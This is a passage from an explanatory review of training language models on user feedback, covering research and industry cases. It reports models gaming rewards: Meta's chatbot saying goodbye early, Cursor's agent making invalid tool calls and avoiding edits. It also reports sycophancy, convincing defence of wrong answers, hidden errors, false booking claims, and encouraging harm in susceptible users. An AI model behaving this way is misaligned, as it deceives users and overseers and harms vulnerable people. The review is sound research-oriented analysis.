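| Heart or thumbs up | The user liked the answer or the conversation | A small minority, often in personal chats |
| Thumbs down | The user disliked the answer, but not why | Users who are somewhat less likely to come back |
| Thanks or praise | The answer worked, or the user wants more of the same | Satisfied users, and some who are coaxing a model past its safety rules |
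| Complaint | Something is wrong, and sometimes how to fix it | Users who still need a better answer, and some whose requests the model rightly refused |
| Rephrased request | The answer missed the point, or the request was unclear | Users who are still trying |
| Edit | What the user wanted instead | Users who are putting the work to use |
| Accepting or discarding the work | Whether it was good enough to use | Everyone who uses the tool |

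Chatbot users rarely write praise. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. About 17% criticised the previous answer, 1% praised it and 82% did neither. The people who trained Tetris agents gave more praise than correction, but they had agreed to give feedback, whereas a satisfied chatbot user can move on to the next request.

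The amount of feedback found depends on what counts as feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the second message of 30. They counted a message as negative feedback if the user rephrased the request, said the answer was wrong, explained how to correct it or asked for something it had left out, such as a label on the y-axis of a plot.

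Users can also praise a model to steer it. In LMSYS, a collection of conversations from a site where people compare chatbots, Liu and colleagues found that many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get around a model's safety rules. Users praised the model to encourage it to continue, much as the kitchen trainers rewarded the robot for what it should do next. In WildChat, by contrast, the requests that led to praise were the best written on average.

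Buttons are easier to interpret than messages, but few people press them. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages, often to end a conversation on a friendly note. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, so they don't show that more hearts would make users stay.

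Users give feedback without extra effort when they accept or discard a model's work. The code editor Cursor suggests a programmer's next change, and she accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor's model handles over 400 million requests a day and that the company trains it on which suggestions people accept. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation that records a rejection if the programmer hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds, so it can record one when she was only interrupted.

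### Do complaints make answers better?

Liu and colleagues tested whether a complaint helps a model write a better answer. They took requests whose original answers had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini answer each one twice, once given only the request and once also given the old answer and the complaint. A reward model then compared the two new answers. It rated the answer written with the complaint higher 48% of the time when its own input included the complaint, but only 19% of the time when it did not.

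They also trained two small models on the new answers, with 20,000 conversations per run. When Mistral-7B was trained on WildChat data, using the complaints increased its score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, from 5.77 to 6.32. But its score on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, fell from 51.7 to 31.8. WildBench scores fell in every such comparison, with both models and both collections of conversations. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow the requests less closely.

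Some of the noise may have come from how they found the complaints. They used GPT-4o-mini, which detected only 36% of the messages containing feedback in the conversations they had labelled in full. Of the messages it flagged, 61% contained feedback.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful and the evaluation is at fault. They started with good answers to 500 difficult requests and planted four kinds of error in them to make 2,000 faulty answers. One error, for example, removed the condition from a database command, so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. A larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a smaller one, Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the answers. A stronger model that had the correction for each error checked whether they had succeeded.

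| Feedback | Errors fixed by the larger model | Errors fixed by the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 49% |
| Says only that something is wrong | 90% | 60% |
| Names the problem | 93% | 66% |
| Explains how to fix it | 96% | 81% |

Even a bare "that's wrong" helped, and a full correction helped the smaller model three times as much. With 1,000 complaints from real conversations, feedback raised the share of complaints the larger model dealt with from 70% to 89%, and the smaller model's share from 26% to 53%.

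Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked an AI judge which of two revisions was better, without telling it about the complaint. They looked at the cases where only the revision written with feedback had fixed the fault. On the real conversations, the judge picked that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. On the planted errors, the figures were 55% and 81%. Ties counted as failures, so guessing would not necessarily have scored 50%.

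They attribute this to a judge's tendency to miss faults it could not have fixed by itself. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's revisions, it chose correctly in 88% of cases where it had fixed the error unaided, and in 72% of those where it had needed feedback. Revisions made without feedback also contained more stylistic changes, which the judge seemed to favor.

The evidence from planted errors is strong because the researchers knew what was wrong, but the evidence from real conversations is weaker. When a human annotator and the AI each judged whether a revision had dealt with the complaint, they agreed only slightly (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers had also discarded about half of the complaints, the ones that applied only to one person, such as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan.

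They also did not train a model on the feedback, so their results do not overturn Liu and colleagues' training results. A blind spot in the judge would not easily explain those training results, since GPT-4 scored both benchmarks with the same instructions, and complaints helped on one and hurt on the other. A complaint clearly can help a model repair the answer it is about, but it is much less certain that training on thousands of unsorted complaints improves answers to other people.

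### A reward model built from conversations

Before training on the user reactions in WildChat, Peng and colleagues used a language model to label each one. The five labels ranged from outright rejection to clear satisfaction, and the model was to choose the neutral one when a reaction was unclear. Relevant follow-up questions counted as mild approval, although Liu and colleagues would have counted some of them as complaints. After discarding the neutral reactions, Peng and colleagues had 186,000 examples rated from 1 to 4.

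The usual reward model learns from pairs of answers, but here each answer had only its own label. WildReward therefore learns three probabilities: that the user's reaction was above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score is

R = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the answer scores 2.7. This method uses the order of the labels without assuming that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4.

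The version of WildReward with 8 billion parameters scored 69.7% on a test in which the wrong answer may be more attractive in style or length. The best of eight conventional reward models, some with 70 billion parameters, scored 62.8%. Peng and colleagues suggest that users readily complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. On RewardBench, a more general test, WildReward scored 86.0%, lower than most of the conventional models, the best of which scored 95.1%. Feedback from ten times as many users produced a better reward model when the amount of data was the same.

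Some angry users complained because the model had correctly refused a dangerous request, and a reward model trained on these complaints learns that refusing is bad. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 labels based on such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. The corrections raised the smaller version's accuracy on requests that a model should refuse from 29% to 90%, but lowered its accuracy on harmless requests from 97% to 72%.

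### Learning from the words themselves

An answer that is "correct but repetitive" and one that is "concise but full of typos" can both score 0.8, and the score doesn't show how they differ. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead train a model on the written feedback. Given a request and the feedback an answer received, the model learns to produce that answer. Bad answers are still useful examples, because the model learns from them what kind of answer people call incoherent. To get a good answer, the user puts the praise she would like to give before her request.

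After ideal training, the probability of answer y to request x, given feedback c, is

π(y | x, c) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × P(c | x, y)

where π_ref is the original model and the last factor is the probability that y would receive that feedback. Suppose the original model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%. If reviewers would call the first "correct and clear" with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.9, both products are 0.09. A model asked for a "correct and clear" answer therefore gives each half the time.

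In the second stage of training, the model answers requests with praise attached, receives new feedback on those answers and learns from it in the same way. When Luo and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and to 38.7% after the second. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several answers to the same question against one another, reached 38.4%.

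Verbal feedback therefore worked about as well as numerical feedback. Both came from another language model, GPT-5-nano, not from users. When GPT-5-nano imitated the vaguer comments of ordinary users instead of a professional reviewer's, accuracy was 2.5 points lower. The researchers also chose examples for the first stage based on whether the answers were correct, a method that would be harder to use for poems or advice.

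The method still depends on the reviewers' tastes. Luo and colleagues show that its ideal result is the same as that of RLHF with a drift penalty of weight 1 and a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability of the requested praise. If reviewers praise flattery, the model will flatter when asked for a response that earns praise. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained on complete critiques may learn to follow even incorrect ones.

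### When "be briefer" should apply

A user who says "be briefer" may want one shorter email, shorter emails in general or shorter answers to everything. A model over-generalises when it applies her feedback where she did not intend it. Luo and colleagues had a similar problem when the praise they requested included "concise". The model wrote shorter answers, the reviewer called them concise, and training on that comment made the next answers shorter still. They stopped the shrinking by removing all praise that mentioned length, but this also kept the model from learning when a short answer is better.

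Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, developed a more selective method called C3PO. It starts with a single instruction, such as to answer Python coding questions with code only, and builds three sets of requests:

- requests where the instruction applies, such as writing a queue in Python;
- requests that look similar but where it does not, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing;
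- unrelated requests, such as when the Haitian revolution began.

For prompts where the instruction applies, the model revises its own answers to follow it, and training teaches the model to prefer the revisions. For the other prompts, training teaches it to keep giving its original answers. A model trained with C3PO followed instructions about as well as a model that had them in its prompt, with 30% less over-generalisation. But the method relies on GPT-4 to work out where an instruction applies, which is easy for "code only for Python questions" and hard for a bare "be briefer".

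*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes SLIFT, a system that classifies feedback by comparing it with the user's original request. SLIFT splits each message into separate points. A point is a "Fix" if an answer must address it to fully satisfy the request, and a "Spec", or optional refinement, if an answer could leave it out. Points that are unclear, contradictory or unrelated are labelled "Null", and the model doesn't learn from them. If a user asked for 100 words and got 300, "be briefer" would be a Fix, but if she had not mentioned length, it would be a Spec.

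SLIFT then trains two small add-ons for the same language model. The first learns from Fixes by imitating what the model would predict if it were given them, which changes how the model normally answers. The second learns from Specs. It takes each new request and the first add-on's answer, and either leaves the answer alone or generates instructions for changing it.

Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way on 15,000 of the examples that Peng and colleagues had collected. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose by 3.8 points to 69.7%, while its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. When they sent Fixes and Specs through the same add-on, the IFEval score was 67.6%. When they gave the second add-on no examples of answers to leave alone, the score was 57.6%, about 8 points lower than before this training. This is indirect evidence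 about over-generalisation, but it suggests a model needs to learn when not to apply a preference.

Real feedback was also much less useful than simulated feedback. Li and colleagues had another AI model check whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, specific and actionable, and whether it identified a problem. Simulated users' feedback met all four conditions in 97% of tasks, compared with 50% for real users' feedback. Methods tested only on simulated complaints, including Luo and colleagues', may therefore work less well with real ones.

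### Training on hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart from a user. Across ten earlier versions of their chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, varying only the weight on hearts, and tested them on Meta AI's users.

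| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase was small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to about 128. The chatbot became more cheerful, and the gains were greatest in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so hearts mainly rewarded tone. The next section describes OpenAI's trouble with an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o.

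The "bye" column shows reward hacking. People often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model trained with the greatest weight on hearts began to say goodbye in the middle of conversations, sometimes turn after turn. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Knox and Stone's frogs stayed away from the water because reaching it would end the praise, but here the praise came at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye early.

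Han and colleagues limited the problem by choosing a lower weight. They suggest it would be better to reward predicted hearts only when an answer also scores highly for helpfulness, but left this for later work. Their reward model also gave lower scores to justified refusals. Filtering its training data helped only slightly, so they relied on the separate safety reward.

### Training on edits at Cursor

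Cursor also trains Composer, an agent that writes and changes code, on its users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post that Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. The company collects reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it if it hasn't become noticeably worse. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the feedback is about the model being trained. This matters because people judge what a learner is doing now.

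In live comparisons, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The company reports these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error.

Jackson and colleagues also disclose two cases of reward hacking, in which the agent learned to avoid penalties without getting better at its task. Composer has to call tools, for example to read a file, and the company originally threw out any example with an invalid call. Training then favoured invalid calls on tasks where the agent was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not receive a negative reward. The company fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In the second case, the agent learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The rate of edits fell until the company changed the reward.

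Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live use, because people with work to do will not put up with it, and that each attempt is in effect a bug report. This holds for faults that users notice and that affect the reward. But the company found the excess clarifying questions through its own monitoring, and a user who gets one sensible-looking question cannot tell that the agent now asks such questions to avoid writing code.

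## What goes wrong when the feedback rewards the wrong thing?

The Meta chatbot that learned to say goodbye early was maximising its reward as designed, but the reward was flawed because a heart from a user is only loosely related to the quality of the conversation. Feedback is misspecified if it departs from the true objective, or if the learner interprets it using a wrong model of the person giving it. Earlier sections covered misinterpretation, such as the positive reward cycles that appear when an algorithm collects praise that people meant as information. Faults in the feedback itself, or in the reward model built from it, have four main causes.

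| Cause | Example | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| The trainer makes a mistake | A student tries a program on two easy inputs and approves it, although it fails on harder ones | More time, better-informed judges, help from an AI model |
| The trainer cannot see what matters | A simulated robot hand only appears to grasp a ball | A fuller view, or a learner that allows for what she could not see |
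| The trainer's approval differs from her interest | Someone tempted to take drugs gives a thumbs-up for encouragement | Ratings given after the consequences are known, filters for harmful answers |
| The reward model generalises wrongly | Longer answers were better in the training data, so a rambling answer gets a high score | Limits on drift, fresh comparisons, several reward models, audits |

The causes can combine. A contractor in a hurry may approve a false answer that sounds confident, and a reward model trained on her choice may then overrate confident answers to different kinds of questions.

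### Raising the score too far

Over-optimisation begins when a higher score stops meaning better answers. To find that point, researchers have to measure the true objective repeatedly during training, and asking people each time would be expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, chose between pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its choices. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and used the gold model to check whether the answers were improving.

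They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, PPO changes the language model itself. With both methods, the small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the gold scores:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

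R is the gold score, which starts at 0. The distance d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model, and is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The number α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly further movement eats into it. (This β is not the weight of the drift penalty.)

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the formula for best-of-n sampling. The gold score is 0.75 at distance 1, peaks at 1 at distance 2, and falls back to 0 at distance 4. Reaching distance 2 requires the reward model to choose from about 150 answers, and reaching distance 4 requires about 24 million. Best-of-n sampling therefore moves away from the original model slowly, whereas reinforcement learning can go much further. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

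Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. In its training data, for example, longer answers may always have been better, but a language model that keeps making its answers longer will eventually make them worse. Random errors in the reward model's scores would not explain the fall. If the errors vary as much as the true quality does, and both follow a bell curve, then true quality would still rise, on average by half a point for every point the score gains.

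Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training, but it did not over-optimise more.

The drift penalty helped less than its use in RLHF might suggest. At any given distance from the original model, the gold score was the same with and without it. The penalty only made training settle earlier, which had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend on their settings. Stopping early is useful if a developer knows when to stop, but outside such an experiment, developers have no gold score to help them decide.

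Another remedy is to collect fresh comparisons as the model changes. If training covers the same total distance in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of βd × log k. Four rounds would add about 1.4βd. The prediction relies on simplifying assumptions, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

A developer can also train several reward models, called an ensemble, and use the lowest of their scores, much as the cautious robot in *Inverse Reward Design* chose the route with the best worst case. If three models score a rambling answer 3, 0.8 and 0.5, the answer earns only 0.5. This protects against mistakes that one model makes alone. But if all three learned from the same data that longer is better, they will all overrate the answer. Gao and colleagues mention that reward models are substantially correlated, though they give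 this as a reason why their own results might not carry over to human judges.

The experiment used models from the GPT-3 series, so its exact curves are dated, but later work has extended the basic finding. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues that found the same rise and fall in methods with no separate reward model. The 2026 paper also notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect. Such a law would help developers decide how far they can safely train a model on a given set of comparisons.

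The gold model leaves out the other three causes. Its choices were correct by definition, whereas people can choose an answer that only looks like what they wanted.

### A reward that favoured goblins

A reward can also favour a behaviour nobody was looking for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. A single mention was harmless, and nobody had written a test to catch the increase.

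The first clue was that the goblins appeared mostly in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses had about 78 times as many mentions per response as the others. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher.

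Training applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as mentions of creatures increased with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. According to OpenAI, answers that mentioned creatures later became examples for the model to imitate, which strengthened the habit. The company found many such examples in GPT-5.5's training data, along with an excess of references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

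OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had that personality. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its coding tool. The audit found a plausible cause, but the account doesn't cleanly measure how well filtering the data worked. The comparison of rewards is also stronger evidence than the correlated trends used to explain how the mentions spread.

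A strange word is easy to search for. An audit for flattery is harder, because someone has to decide when agreement is deserved.

### Do people prefer to hear that they are right?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more favourable feedback on an argument when the user said she liked it. When a user suggested a wrong answer while admitting she was unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When users questioned correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. These assistants are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about today's assistants.

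To see whether human feedback was responsible, the researchers examined 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A statistical model then used these features to predict which answer people preferred. It was right 71.3% of the time on comparisons it had not seen, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

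Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. People were also more likely to choose truthful answers. No single feature of an answer changed the probability that people would choose it by more than about 6 percentage points.

A small preference can have a large effect once a model is trained to maximise it. Suppose people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the agreeable answer's score is then about 0.24 higher. If the original model gives each answer half the time, the exact solution to the RLHF objective gives the agreeable answer 56% of the time when the penalty for drifting from the original model has a weight of 1, and 92% of the time when the weight is 0.1.

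Anthropic's reinforcement learning had mixed effects on sycophancy in Claude 2. Some kinds increased during training, but the model was already sycophantic before this stage, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that earlier training probably contributed too.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives more weight to these other influences. It examined three collections of human comparisons, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. In such cases, a preference for agreement and a preference for the right answer favor the same response.

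*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared the preference data used to train several models with the example answers those models learned to imitate earlier in training. It identified a pattern in the models' internal activity associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly each dataset matched it. Both kinds of data matched the pattern, and preference data matched it more strongly only for OLMo 3, an openly documented language model. This measure is indirect, and similar data can have different effects at different stages of training. Still, a developer who cleans only the preference data may leave much of the sycophancy in place.

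### Would better-informed judges help?

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote answers that either corrected the user or persuasively agreed with the misconception. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

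Crowd workers without internet access compared the explained corrections with the sycophantic answers. They usually preferred the corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. When they chose the sycophantic answer, it was because they couldn't tell which persuasive answer was true. Flattery cannot explain these choices, since the workers did not hold the mistaken belief themselves.

The researchers then measured how much a better judge would help. A model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each misconception, and a judge picked the best one. For the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A perfect judge, which always preferred a truthful answer, still picked a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, presumably because it had no truthful answer to choose. Since the perfect judge had access to the facts,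 its result is an upper limit on what better judges could achieve.

A simpler change also made the same reward model's choices less sycophantic. The researchers began each conversation it scored with a request for truthful answers and the assistant's agreement to give them. The model still did far worse than the perfect judge.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided this behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

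OpenAI first attributed the problem, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to focusing too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the update had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, as well as changes to the model's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs-based reward from that of the other changes.

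Several checks took place before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers said that the model felt slightly off |
| Dedicated test for sycophancy | None was part of the release process |

OpenAI released the update because it had done well in trials with users. But such trials partly measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the company had just added to the reward. If users approve of flattery, a model trained to earn their approval will also do well in a trial that measures approval. The testers who disliked the model's manner judged it independently of those ratings.

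OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers looked good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers. In its first account, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in its feedback. Neither account reports how much these changes reduced sycophancy.

### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

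Users of the updated GPT-4o could often tell that it was flattering them. It would be worse if a model learned to make mistakes its judges could not detect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in two tasks. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

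The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model. One used a reward model based on judgements of similar arguments, and the other used a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a third reward model, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. They chose this reward because they had noticed that people usually tried a few simple tests.

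They then hired 35 people to judge arguments, with up to three minutes for each, and ten students to judge programs, with up to ten minutes for each. Judges earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after the training. The rate for wrong answers in the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after the training.

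| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Judges' errors, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Human judges approved more answers after the training, but the models were barely more accurate. With the specific reward model, the judges did worse than chance. Lack of effort was not the reason, since they used their full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

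The trained models had become better at defending mistakes. They invented more plausible evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read, so the judges relied on tests, which the programs often passed despite being wrong. One program passed all of its judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's easier-to-read attempt passed 58.3%.

There are serious reasons to doubt these numbers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. In a longer version of the critique, Chandna and colleagues call their counter-evidence only partial, but they think the bugs are enough to put the original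 conclusions in doubt.

The study therefore shows that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate, but it doesn't show that ordinary RLHF usually has this effect. The judges did make mistakes in evaluating the answers, regardless of how those answers were produced.

Wen and colleagues suggest having AI models help judges by writing test cases, criticising answers or debating them with one another. They note that most studies of such help had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. Help that finds obvious mistakes may be of little use when a program already passes its judge's tests.

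### What if the trainer sees only part of what happened?

The judges in Wen and colleagues' study could see the passage and the program, but someone who asks an AI agent to install software may see only its final report. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF does in that situation.

In their example, an agent can send an error message to a place where the user will never see it. Suppose that a failed installation is worth −4 to her if she sees the error, and −5 if she doesn't, because she then can't fix it. When she sees no message, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent left the computer alone, which is worth 0, and a 10% chance that it hid a failure. She therefore values a silent screen at

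0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5

The human evaluator values silence at −0.5 and an error message at −4, so RLHF trains the agent to hide its errors. Her reasoning is sound, but she can't tell when silence hides a failure.

In general, the trainer compares what two attempts appear to be worth, given what she can see. If each attempt always looks the same to her, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns the apparent return:

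G_obs(s) = the average of G over what the trainer believes happened when she sees O(s)

Here s is the full sequence of events, O(s) is the part she sees, and G is the true return. For a hidden failure, G_obs is −0.5 and G is −5, so she overestimates the return by 4.5. When G_obs is lower than G, she underestimates the return.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best to the trainer is not truly the best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, the agent appears to do better than it does, for example by hiding errors. In overjustification, it sacrifices some actual performance to make a good impression, for example by filling the screen with unnecessary reassuring messages.

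We can see why by averaging over everything a policy does:

apparent return = true return + average overestimate − average underestimate

The learned policy looks at least as good to the trainer as the truly best policy, but its true return is lower. The trainer must therefore either overestimate the learned policy more than the best one, which happens in deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which happens in overjustification. This argument holds even if the agent does not intend to deceive anyone.

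The remedy is to account for the trainer's limited view when interpreting her feedback. If the algorithm knows that she values silence at −0.5 because she is 90% sure that nothing happened, it need not conclude that every silent attempt is worth −0.5. But her feedback on silence gives only one equation for two unknowns, the value of an untouched computer and the value of a hidden failure. Values of 0 and −5 fit it, and so do 1 and −14. Other comparisons may determine the two values, but Lang and colleagues show that sometimes no amount of feedback can. Accounting for the trainer's view improved performance in small experiments. However, the designer must know what the trainer believes, and a wrong model of her beliefs can lead to wrong conclusions about her goals.

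### Finding the users who can be fooled

A model rewarded for users' approval can learn to treat some people worse than others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, on conversations that the simulated users marked as especially good or bad. They used KTO, a training method that works with single ratings.

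The conversations covered four kinds of request, and harmful behaviour appeared or increased within a few rounds in all four. In a therapy-like setting, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When a booking tool failed, the model told users it had booked their tickets. It agreed with political views however extreme, and left out the drawbacks when users asked whether they should try something dangerous.

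At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, giving them background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The rest rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and behave properly with everyone else.

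The extra reward for treating susceptible users differently can be tiny. Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible and give +1 for encouragement and −1 for good advice, while the rest do the opposite. A model that gives everyone good advice earns 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 on average, and one that encourages everyone earns −0.96. A model that can tell the groups apart and responds to each accordingly earns 1. In the experiment, the model learned this last policy, although it earned only 0.04 more than giving everyone good advice.

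Standard tests mostly missed the change. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often stayed the same even when all users in training were susceptible, and when only 2% were, the scores did not differ from the original model's. A test made up of ordinary conversations is unlikely to elicit the behavior the model shows with susceptible users.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding conventional safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data. It also improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly the best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from claiming false bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example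 by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy setting, the model learned to be harmful even though the filter let only borderline conversations through.

The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But all the users were simulated, so the experiment does not show how many real users would reward such behaviour, or whether a model could recognise them from what they write. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters if even a small minority of users would reward the behaviour. They expect paid contractors to be harder to exploit individually, because a model usually knows nothing about the contractor who will judge its answer. The critique of Wen and colleagues, which Carroll also co-wrote, similarly says that feedback from annotators is "importantly different from user feedback".

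### Waiting for the consequences

An assistant that falsely claims to have booked a flight can earn a thumbs-up because the user doesn't discover the lie until she reaches the airport. If she gave her rating after the trip, the lie would not be rewarded. Waiting until the consequences are known could therefore help when the trainer cannot see a problem at the time, or approves of something and later regrets it.

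Wen and colleagues came close to testing this. They trained models on whether answers were correct instead of whether people were likely to approve of them. Those models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled people far less often. The researchers could train models this way because they had answer keys and full sets of tests. The doubts about their code also weaken this evidence.

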